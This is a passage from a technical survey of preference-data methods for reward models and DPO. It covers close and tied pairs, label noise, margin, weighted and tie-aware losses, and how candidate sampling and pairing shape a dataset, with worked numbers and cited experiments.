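Close pairs might still be useful if the policy is trained on them differently. DPO on two similar responses can lower the probability of both. To avoid this, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes using DPO on pairs with larger gaps, then training the policy to imitate the chosen responses from the closest pairs. With 7,387 pairs in the imitation stage, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs.

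This shows that the text of the chosen responses is useful, but not that the comparison is. Imitation doesn't use the rejected response, so if both responses are good, it hardly matters which one is labelled as preferred.

The method's results also depend heavily on the rating threshold. It worked best when it used imitation only for pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1 reduced the length-adjusted win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 reduced it to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. Pairs with rating differences between 0.5 and 1.5 may therefore be more useful as comparisons than as examples to copy. But too much imitation is also harmful in itself, since imitating all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses cut the win rate to 0.3%.

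This remedy has no direct counterpart for a reward model, which doesn't generate responses.

### Pairs with equal ratings at two quality levels

The same researchers also reported raw win rates for their comparison of high-quality and low-quality pairs, in which the two responses in each pair had equal ratings. By this measure too, the low-quality pairs were better for Llama and the high-quality pairs for Mistral.

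| Raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Before DPO | High-quality pairs | Low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The paper reports no standard errors for these runs, but policies with similar win rates had standard errors of about 0.4 to 1 point. The difference between two such policies would have a standard error of about 1.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. The observed differences, 1.2 and 0.5 points, are therefore indistinguishable from chance. The length-adjusted differences, 0.2 and 0.9 points, are about as small. The paper also gives two raw win rates for one baseline, Gao and colleagues' method on Mistral, and these differ by more than any of these differences, at 5.5% in one table and 3.7% in another.

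Training on pairs with equal ratings lowered Llama's win rate at both quality levels, by 3.9 and 2.6 points. The ratings gave no basis for preferring either response in a pair, so these drops suggest that DPO on ties can do some damage whether the responses are good or bad. Mistral, however, improved slightly.

### Experiments that favour small gaps

Small gaps have also given better results. In another test, Deng and colleagues chose pairs whose two responses were most alike on a measure of how strongly the prompt predicts the text. With 6,000 such pairs from UltraFeedback, an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.2%, compared with 22.7% for random pairs. On a version of the dataset with the model's own responses, the figures were 35.0% and 31.5%. For the less developed base model, similar pairs were 1.6 points better than random pairs on one dataset and 0.5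 points worse on the other. Perhaps a more capable policy can learn from finer differences, which would fit Gao and colleagues' results on model size. But two responses can be alike on this measure and still differ greatly in quality.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They trained reward models and DPO policies on four datasets, keeping only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. This selection consistently beat five other methods and did better than the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

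Qi and colleagues ranked the gaps by signed value, so the pairs they selected should include those whose labels the implicit reward most strongly contradicts. Training on such pairs gave very poor results in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The two teams measured the gaps with different models, which may account for some of the conflict. Deng and colleagues trained a small policy on 2,000 pairs from the dataset in question. Qi and colleagues typically used a finished model that its developers had aligned on other data, so a low gap may reflect that model's earlier alignment more than wrong labels.

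Their theoretical argument is that small gaps produce larger gradients and more uncertain predictions. But an uninformative label can also produce a large gradient, and by their own formula the largest gradients come from negative gaps, which they call undesirable. The argument also uses the gradients of the model that selects the pairs, which is usually not the model being trained. The theory therefore doesn't explain the experimental result, though the result still stands.

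Earlier studies had found benefits from training on pairs with wide gaps according to a reward model, and from training on pairs with small gaps according to the policy's implicit reward. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest that both findings might be right because the gaps measure different things. The first estimates how different the responses are, while the second measures how far the policy already separates them. Huang and colleagues subtract the absolute value of the second gap from that of the first, which favours pairs with a clear difference that the policy hasn't learned yet. For two policies, training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure worked better than training on the top 40% by either gap alone.

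They used the absolute value of both gaps to avoid selecting mislabeled pairs. In one pair, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting signed gaps gave the pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average, which would have made it a priority for training. With absolute values, its score was 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. A pair that is "close" for the policy can therefore differ widely in quality, so good results from training on such pairs are not evidence that training on pairs of equal quality helps.

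### When the test labels are noisy too

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs from the same source as the training data. If a quarter of the test labels favour the worse response, a model that ranks every pair correctly by quality scores only 75%, and one that has learned the annotators' habits may score higher.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the training method that looked best depended on which labels counted as correct. They tested their reward models on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. On the original labels, ordinary training did better than their noise-reducing methods, peaking at around 4,500 steps. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated sharply while the noise-reducing methods were stable. The differences between methods came mainly from validation pairs with low signed gaps, where the labels are least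 reliable.

Relabelling with GPT-4 replaces the annotators' errors with GPT-4's, and keeping only the pairs where both agree makes the test easier. Agreement is most common on pairs with a large quality gap, so the third set probably contains few close pairs. If so, it is a poor test of whether a reward model has learned fine distinctions from close pairs.

Other datasets have similar levels of disagreement. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in four public datasets with an independent reward model, which preferred the chosen response in only 70–80% of pairs. They found that such disagreements lower the performance of DPO policies, and that filtering by the reward model's scores alone isn't enough to produce a good dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest choices between responses whose rewards differ by 0.8 to 1.4 would produce this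 much disagreement even if the reward model were perfect.

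## Recording ties and strength of preference in the label and the loss

A developer can keep a pair even if its label is weak or doubtful. Annotators can record a tie or how strongly they prefer one response, or the developer can estimate afterwards how reliable each label is. A modified loss can then use that information.

Each of these methods changes the push on the two scores. In the ordinary loss, the push is $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The push is 0.45 for a close pair with $d = 0.2$ and 0.08 for a wide pair with $d = 2.4$. A negative push brings the two scores closer together.

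### A target of one half

A soft label replaces the definite winner with a probability $t$ that the first response is better. If $d$ is the first score minus the second, the loss and the push are

$$\text{loss} = -t\ln\sigma(d)-(1-t)\ln\sigma(-d), \qquad \text{push} = t-\sigma(d).$$

The gradient is zero when the model's prediction equals $t$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes $t$ from the share of annotators who prefer the first response, or from an AI judge's scores.

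A tie gets a target of one half. The push is then −0.05 on the close pair and −0.42 on the wide one, so a tie hardly changes scores that are already similar but pulls distant scores strongly together. Opposite choices by two annotators would give the same average push, but recording the tie avoids the noise of forced choices.

Ties can also teach a reward model to ignore length. Suppose the model adds 0.002 points per word, and two equally good answers differ by 250 words. The longer one scores 0.5 higher, and a tie label applies a push of −0.12 to that gap. If the answers differ only in length, the model can close the gap only by lowering its length bonus, and enough such ties would remove the bonus. If annotators had to choose and picked the longer answer 62% of the time, their labels would instead support a gap of about 0.5.

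Like any other comparison label, a tie doesn't record how good the responses are. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators could mark "neither response is valid" when both were too bad for a winner to matter, but Wang and colleagues excluded those labels from the dataset.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much finer labels help. They used an existing reward model to simulate annotators, then trained two small reward models on the simulated labels. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on RewardBench.

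| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact preference probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from a tie option. But on test pairs from the training dataset, all the accuracies were between 93% and 94%.

The theory behind the experiment requires only that labels equal the true preference probability on average. If 55% of people prefer the first response, win-or-loss labels have a variance of 0.25. In the simulation, annotators facing that pair record a tie 90% of the time and a win for the first response 10% of the time. These labels also average 0.55, but their variance is only 0.02. The simulated annotators never choose the less popular response, whereas real annotators sometimes would, even with a tie option, so recording ties probably helps less on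 close pairs in practice.

A second experiment fixed the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. As the share rose from zero to 75%, RewardBench accuracy showed no consistent trend, ranging from 75.5% to 77.5% for Llama and from 82.4% to 84.9% for Gemma. Accuracy on the training distribution rose by up to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. The models trained without ties were badly overconfident, and their loss was higher than if they had predicted 50% for every pair. Including ties in training corrected this.

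When 75% of the labels were ties, only 8,192 decisive labels remained, but accuracy barely fell. The models may have learned something from the ties, or the decisive labels they replaced may have been redundant. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the 8,192 labels alone, which would have shown which explanation was right. When every label was a tie, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

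### A model with its own tie probability

Statisticians have had a version of the Bradley–Terry model with ties since 1967, when P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one. It adds a parameter $\theta \ge 1$ that sets how readily people call a tie:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma(d-\ln\theta), \qquad P(2\succ 1)=\sigma(-d-\ln\theta),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1-P(1\succ 2)-P(2\succ 1).$$

At $\theta=1$, ties never happen and the model reduces to the ordinary one. At $\theta=5$, equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time. At the same $\theta$, if the true gap is 2.4, the better response wins 69% of comparisons, 29% are ties, and the worse response wins 2%.

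The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. A tie gives a push of $\sigma(\ln\theta-d)-\sigma(\ln\theta+d)$, which at $\theta=5$ is −0.06 on the close pair and −0.67 on the wide one. A win for the higher-scoring response gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the same two pairs, much more than in the ordinary loss, because choosing a winner when a tie was allowed is evidence of a larger gap.

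Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show that if annotators follow this model but have to choose a winner, and break ties at random, the ordinary loss underestimates every gap. At $\theta=5$, it fits a true gap of 2.4 as 1.6 and a gap of 0.2 as 0.1. The order of the responses doesn't change, so this bias affects how strongly the policy favours good responses but not which ones it favours.

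In a small simulation with a known true reward, a reward model trained with the tie loss estimated gaps more accurately than one trained with the ordinary loss, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 score units on average. The paper's other experiments used DPO, with ties labelled by two language models. Llama labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's data as ties, but Qwen labelled 3,553.

Policies trained with the tie loss beat those trained with ordinary DPO most clearly when the data contained only ties. DPO starts with an implicit reward of zero for every response, and the tie loss has zero gradient when two scores are equal, so a policy trained with this loss only on ties should stay unchanged. The result therefore suggests that ordinary DPO did harm by forcing choices between equal responses, not that the tie loss taught the policy anything.

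*Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the tie loss, with $\theta=5$, to a separate reward model that scores generated videos. Under the ordinary loss, tied videos often received clearly different scores. The tie loss clustered their score differences near zero and kept large differences for decisive wins. Equally good responses should get similar scores, but this result doesn't show whether the model also ranks unequal ones better.

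Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the tie model needlessly complicated for reward modelling. A policy needs useful scores, not a forecast of how often annotators will tie, and using a target of one half for ties requires no extra parameter. They also object that the tie model has only three outcomes, while many annotators give finer ratings.

### Llama 2's margins

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 rated the chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The team turned the rating into a margin $m$, which it subtracted from the score difference:

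$$\text{loss}=-\ln\sigma(d-m), \qquad \text{push}=\sigma(m-d).$$

One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A "negligibly better" label has a margin of 0, so the push on the close pair stays at 0.45. A "significantly better" label has a margin of 3, which raises the push on the wide pair from 0.08 to 0.65, so training keeps widening a gap that the ordinary loss would barely change.

The next table gives each final reward model's accuracy at each rating, on test data for that model's task. The last two columns are calculated by assuming that the helpfulness model always identifies the better response, so that its errors are annotators' minority choices, and that a pair gets the same rating whichever response the annotator chooses.

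| Rating | Margin | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy | Fitted gap without margin | Fitted gap with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 80.7% | 94.3% | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Better | 2 | 67.5% | 76.3% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 60.9% | 65.7% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 54.7% | 55.3% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under these assumptions, the margin triples the widest gap and leaves the smallest unchanged. The scores no longer match annotators' real preference probabilities, and a policy trained on them would favour clearly better responses more strongly at the same KL penalty.

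The margin had a modest effect on ranking. In Meta's ablation, the large margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs, which were already easy, from 79.1% to 80.7%. On the weakest preferences, accuracy went from 54.5% to 54.3%, a change small enough to be chance. Unlike the added safety loss, the margin doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores, because it acts only on the differences between them.

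Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. Its annotators still gave four levels of preference, but according to Liu, Pan and colleagues, training treated the two strongest levels alike and discarded the other two.

### Weighting a label by its strength

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved the strength of the preference outside the logarithm:

$$\text{loss}=-m\ln\sigma(d), \qquad \text{push}=m\,(1-\sigma(d)),$$

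with $m$ equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. The push stays at 0.45 for a slight preference on the close pair and rises to 0.25 for a strong one on the wide pair. If a pair's rating doesn't depend on which response wins, the weight leaves its best-fitting gap unchanged, whereas a margin makes it larger.

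The team compared the three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, starting from either Llama 3.1 70B or a reward model they had already trained on helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | RewardBench, from Llama | RewardBench, from ratings model | Chat-Hard, from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% | 80.3% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Weighted | 92.7% | 93.7% | 83.5% |

The weighted loss did best in both comparisons. It gained on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench that compares good responses with great ones, so giving close pairs less weight in training evidently didn't stop the model from distinguishing two good answers. Weak preferences are also the least reproducible, so their labels may have been the noisiest.

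The team's DPO versions of the losses showed no such difference. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.4% for the ordinary version, 41.1% with the margin and 41.0% with weights, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

Weights can change which response is favored if annotators disagree in strength as well as direction. Suppose 60% slightly prefer response A and 40% think B is much better. The ordinary loss favors A, but with weights of 1 and 3, B gets two-thirds of the total weight. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a minority's strong preferences should outweigh the majority's mild ones. HelpSteer2-Preference averaged each pair's labels before training, so the question didn't arise there.

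### Learning the thresholds

Someone has to choose the margins and weights by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn where one rating ends and the next begins. An annotator gives a rating when a noisy impression of the score difference falls between two thresholds, $a$ and $b$:

$$P(\text{rating})=\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d), \qquad \text{push}=\sigma(a-d)+\sigma(b-d)-1.$$

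When the only labels are "win", "tie" and "loss" and the thresholds are symmetric, this method is the Rao–Kupper model with threshold $\ln\theta$. Tie models can therefore be extended to handle finer ratings.

Suppose training has placed "slightly better" between score differences of 0.5 and 1.5. That label gives a push of 0.36 on the close pair and −0.58 on the wide pair, so it moves both towards a difference of 1. The margin in the Llama 2 loss sets no such upper limit. If an annotator calls a response "slightly better" and the model already scores it 2.4 higher, the loss still pushes the scores further apart.

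The team trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weighted | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The learned thresholds had the best average on both benchmarks, but they won only seven of the 12 individual comparisons with these alternatives. The weighted loss beat the margin on one benchmark and lost on the other, so its advantage in HelpSteer2-Preference may not be general. These comparisons don't include the ordinary loss, but *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared it with several other losses and found that it gave the best balance across RewardBench's categories.

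Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model scored the wrong response higher, the margin averaged 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary reward model. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by eight would reduce its margin by a similar amount without correcting any mistakes. More convincingly, the learned thresholds predicted the strength of preference within one level for 72.5% of test pairs. When the team instead fitted thresholds to finished reward models, the best result was 48.7%.

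HelpSteer2's annotators couldn't mark a tie, so an overall preference of zero, the middle level, came from averaging labels in opposite directions. A model that treats zero as a tie may learn that two responses are about equal when people disagree about which is better.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators may use a rating scale differently even when they agree on the better response. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by showing an annotator two preference pairs and asking which has the clearer winner. The score difference in the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

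$$\text{loss}=-\ln\sigma(d_{\text{strong}}-d_{\text{weak}}), \qquad \text{push on the stronger pair}=\sigma(d_{\text{weak}}-d_{\text{strong}}).$$

Training treats $d_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If the stronger pair has a difference of 2.4 and the weaker pair 0.2, the push to increase the stronger pair's difference is only 0.10. If the two differences are swapped, the push is 0.90.

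The formula works for a separate reward model, but the team tested it only with DPO. In the first experiment, the preference with the larger gap in UltraFeedback ratings counted as the stronger one. One version matched pairs at random, so pairs with wide gaps were the stronger one more often. Because only the stronger pair gets an update, those pairs had more influence on training. In the other version, every pair was the stronger one equally often.

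| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Weighted by ratings | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Stronger preference, random matching | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Stronger preference, equal turns | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Equal turns made the implicit reward much better at ranking close pairs and worse at ranking wide ones. Overall accuracy rose by almost nine points because close pairs are common in the test set, but the policy won less often than with random matching. This supports the Llama 2 team's belief that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for the policy, at least in DPO.

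The nine points don't seem to come from the annotations. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the annotations with uninformative ones, the equal-turns version became slightly more accurate. The random version got worse on every measure, so the annotations did matter there.

In a more realistic test, the language model GPT-4.1 answered the questions for 5,000 preference pairs. Random matching won 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and margins from ratings won 56.9%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the rating differences 75.4% of the time. The study had no human annotators, so it doesn't show whether people find these questions easier than a rating scale. People would have to read four responses to answer each question.

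### Flipping, smoothing and adaptive margins

Ties and ratings help only if the annotator recorded them correctly. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues used the average score gap from ten reward models to decide which labels to doubt, then tried three ways of handling the doubtful labels.

Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses. If the original label favoured the higher-scoring response, the push changes from 0.45 to −0.55 on the close pair and from 0.08 to −0.92 on the wide one. This corrects a reversed label but is very harmful if the original label was correct. The 20% of the data with the lowest signed gaps contained useful comparisons labelled in the wrong direction. After the team flipped those labels, reward models trained on those pairs improved on the validation set.

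Label smoothing lowers the target from 1 to $1-\alpha$. The resulting loss is the ordinary one plus a constant multiple of the score difference:

$$\text{loss}=-(1-\alpha)\ln\sigma(d)-\alpha\ln\sigma(-d)=-\ln\sigma(d)+\alpha d.$$

Smoothing therefore lowers the push by $\alpha$ on every pair. At $\alpha=0.1$, the push falls from 0.45 to 0.35 on the close pair and from 0.08 to −0.02 on the wide one. When labels are unanimous, smoothing at this $\alpha$ makes the score difference settle at 2.2 instead of growing indefinitely.

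Even on the tenth of the data with the widest gaps, smoothing reduced overfitting and substantially improved validation results. *GRAM* (2025) calls smoothing critical for its reward models, but notes that it has often failed to help language models in other kinds of training.

The adaptive margin is the pair's average gap across the ten models. It works like Llama 2's margin but needs no ratings, and it can be negative. The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but this is presumably a misprint. Suppose the ten models score the rejected response 3 points higher on average, and the model in training scores it 2.4 points higher. Without a margin, the push would be 0.92, and the margin of −3 reduces it to 0.35. A pair with an average gap near zero gets almost no margin, so its push is almost unchanged.

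The team then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model or the margin alone, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose rapidly and erratically late in training. It rose steadily when the team had also flipped or smoothed the doubtful labels while training the reward model. GPT-4 judged all the modified methods clearly better than the ordinary one on harmful prompts, but the improvement on helpfulness prompts was smaller. The margin alone evidently doesn't protect against wrong labels, perhaps because it mostly strengthens preferences that the ten models already share.

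### When errors gather in close pairs

Many noise-robust losses assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues tried traditional methods of this kind and found them poorly suited to preferences.

Suppose half the pairs have a true gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 2.4. Suppose also that annotators' labels are reversed in 30% of the close pairs and 2% of the wide ones, or 16% overall. The recorded labels then favour the better response in 52% of close pairs and 90% of wide ones. The table shows the gap each loss would fit with plenty of data.

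| Loss | Close pairs, true gap 0.2 | Wide pairs, true gap 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Smoothing with $\alpha=0.16$ | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Correction for a 16% flip rate | 0.12 | no finite value |
| Correction for 30% and 2% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Smoothing halves the score difference in wide pairs, even though almost all their labels were correct. The uniform correction makes that difference too large. If 16% of labels really were reversed, even a unanimous preference would produce only 84% agreement among the labels. Labels in the wide pairs agree 90% of the time, so the loss keeps increasing their score difference without limit. The same correction is too small for the close pairs.

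Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon$. With $p=\sigma(d)$, their loss and push are

$$\text{loss}=-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)\big], \qquad \text{push}=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the push from the close pair is 0.19, so that pair loses more than half of its influence. The wide pair, with $\varepsilon=0.02$, has a push of 0.08 and loses almost none. The method also discounts labels that conflict strongly with the model's scores. If the rejected response scores 5 higher than the chosen one and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the push is 0.05, compared with 0.99 in the ordinary loss and 0.89 with smoothing.

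They reversed labels in UltraFeedback according to a rule based on features such as length, and trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the altered data. The table gives the accuracy of the implicit reward on clean test pairs. "Debiased" is a DPO loss that corrects for a uniform flip rate.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Smoothing | Debiased | Flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
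| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Label errors that greatly reduced the other methods' accuracy barely affected the per-pair method. But the test suits it unusually well, because a formula of the same type, based partly on the same features, chose which labels to reverse. Real mistakes may be much harder to predict. The policies also differed less than the accuracies suggest. With no added errors, the method's win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for ordinary DPO. With 40% of labels reversed, the figures were 69.8% and 64.4%.

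Labels alone can't determine the flip rate of a close pair. If the better response wins 52% of the time, the true gap could be 0.08 with no mistakes, or 0.2 with 30% of labels reversed. The method has to use features of the pair to distinguish these cases. Its guarantee that the flip estimates will converge assumes that the model already predicts real preferences accurately. Extra labels on some close pairs, including repeat labels from the same people, would provide more direct evidence of the flip rate.

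### One pair under each loss

The pair from the start has scores of 2.0 and 0.9, a difference of 1.1. The table shows how each method would push that difference if an annotator called the first response "slightly better", and which fault in the labels or the training the method addresses.

| Method | Push | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.25 | – |
| Tie recorded instead, target of one half | −0.25 | Forced choices between equal responses |
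| Tie recorded instead, tie model with $\theta=5$ | −0.31 | Forced choices, and gaps that they shrink |
| Soft label of 75% | 0.00 | Slight preferences that count as certain |
| Margin of 1 | 0.48 | Gaps too small for clear differences |
| Weight of 1 (3 for "much better") | 0.25 (0.75) | Weak labels that count as much as strong ones |
| Learned thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 | −0.05 | Margins chosen by guesswork |
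| Stronger than a pair with a difference of 0.2 | 0.29 | Inconsistent use of rating scales |
| Label flipped | −0.75 | A label known to be reversed |
| Smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.15 | Overconfidence and evenly spread mistakes |
| Flip probability of 40% for this pair | 0.07 | Mistakes that gather in recognisable pairs |

The margin and the soft label treat "slightly better" in opposite ways. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, and the soft label uses that percentage as its target. A score difference of 1.1 already predicts 75%, so the soft label doesn't push the scores further apart. The margin almost doubles the push, even though the annotator judged the response only slightly better. For close pairs, the soft label is easier to justify because it also limits how far apart the scores are pushed.

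With most of these methods, the reward model still learns any bias that annotators share. If annotators consistently call the longer of two equal answers "slightly better", a model trained with soft labels or a margin learns to score longer answers higher, and smoothing only reduces this effect. Recording ties would correct it, but only if annotators recognise that the answers are equal.

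## Choosing which pairs to collect and which to keep

A developer determines much of the mix of pairs before labeling, by choosing which models write the responses, how many they write, and which two go into each pair. Filtering can later remove pairs or correct their labels, but it can't add kinds of pairs that were never collected.

### How sampling sets the mix

If a policy's answers to a prompt are acceptable 90% of the time, both answers in a random pair will be acceptable 81% of the time. Many developers instead sample several answers, score them with an existing reward model, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest. That pair is good–good only if every candidate was acceptable. The table is for the case where the reward model correctly identifies the best and worst candidates.

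| Acceptable answers | Pairing | Good–good | Good–bad | Bad–bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Two at random | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 20% | Best and worst of five | under 0.1% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | Two at random | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | Best and worst of five | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 90% | Two at random | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 90% | Best and worst of five | 59% | 41% | under 0.1% |

With 50 candidates instead of five, almost all pairs would be good–bad, even for the 90% policy. Because prompts vary in difficulty, a real dataset will contain more same-level pairs than the table shows for the same average.

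The gap between the best and worst answers also grows with the number of candidates. If quality is normally distributed, two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of five by 2.3, and the best and worst of 200 by 5.5. Using every pair from a set of candidates, as OpenAI did with its rankings, gives the same average gap as random pairing.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a low temperature the answers are nearly identical, so the two in a pair are close in quality, whatever level the policy has reached. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, and a very high one also lowers their average quality.

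Drawing the two answers from different models also widens the gap. If one model is better by one standard deviation, the average gap grows from 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. But the weaker model still writes the better answer in 24% of pairs, and a developer who always marks the stronger model's answer as chosen would mislabel those pairs.

For part of the data in Anthropic's 2022 project, a reward model picked each displayed response from 16 candidates. This raised the average quality of the responses but narrowed the gap in quality between the two in each pair. If the model had always picked the best candidate, average quality would have risen by 1.8 standard deviations, and the average gap would have shrunk from 1.1 to 0.6 standard deviations.

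Generating responses costs much less than labelling them, so a developer can also generate a large pool and pay to label only the most informative comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes this approach for DPO.

### Best against worst, or something nearer

Pairing the best answer with the worst stops helping when there are many candidates. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 5 to 200 responses per prompt from each of four policies, then trained each policy with DPO on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Sampling more responses brought no lasting improvement, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B got steadily worse as the number of samples grew.

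The team then took seven responses from each set of 200: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These give 21 possible pairings, and the team trained each of the four policies separately on each pairing. In most cases, the best results came from preferring the response two standard deviations above the mean to the one two below. This pairing gave the instruction-tuned Llama a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about three points more than preferring the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring. Preferring the response two standard deviations above the mean to the one only one above gave 34.6%. No pairing left a policy worse than it had been before DPO.

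Two standard deviations below the mean is roughly the fifth-lowest score out of 200, so the rejected response that gave better results was only a few places from the bottom. The lowest-scoring response may often be obviously broken, for example by repeating itself or stopping halfway. A policy can learn to avoid such text without learning anything about ordinary answers. The training losses fit this explanation. Of the six pairings Xiao and colleagues tracked, best-over-worst had the lowest loss but not the best results, and they suspect overfitting.

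They recommend taking the chosen response from all the candidates and the rejected one from the worst of five random samples. With this rule, adding more candidates improved the policies up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. The exact position of the rejected response probably matters less than keeping it out of the extreme tail.

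Results differ when there are few candidates. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) trained image generators with DPO on four images per prompt. Training on pairs with the largest gap gave the best results, followed by training on all six pairs, then on pairs with the smallest gap. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding because the best and worst of four images differ by only about two standard deviations, well below the range where they found problems.

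Both experiments trained policies, but broken responses are more useful for training a reward model, which must score whatever the policy writes. A few are enough, because a comparison with an almost certain winner provides little information. Broken responses can also lead the reward model to learn the wrong criterion. If every rejected response is in the wrong language, for example, the model can fit the labels by checking only the language.

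### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

A wide quality gap is most useful when the two responses differ in little else. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this into a score for each pair:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, $e$ is the number of token edits (roughly, word changes) that turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the starting policy gives them. A pair with a reward difference of 0.04 and a total distance of 500 scores 0.000020. A pair with a reward difference of 0.03 and a total distance of 300 scores higher, at 0.000025. NormBT makes a similar correction inside a reward model's loss.

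The researchers tested how the source of the responses matters by building several datasets from the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and training small policies on them with DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Policy's own responses, best over worst of five | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, best over worst of five | 15.9% | 24.6% |
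| Mistral 7B, best over worst of five | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral, labelled by a reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same responses, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The last two rows use identical responses, so only the labels can explain the difference between them. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs, so the fixed rule contradicted it in about 30%. Policies trained with the fixed rule did worse than the untrained policy on six of eight measures. They also picked up Gemma's style, including its emojis. Of the most prominent changes that GPT-4o-mini listed in the Llama 3.2 policy's answers, 23% were real improvements after training with the fixed rule, compared with 34% after training on the reward model's labels.

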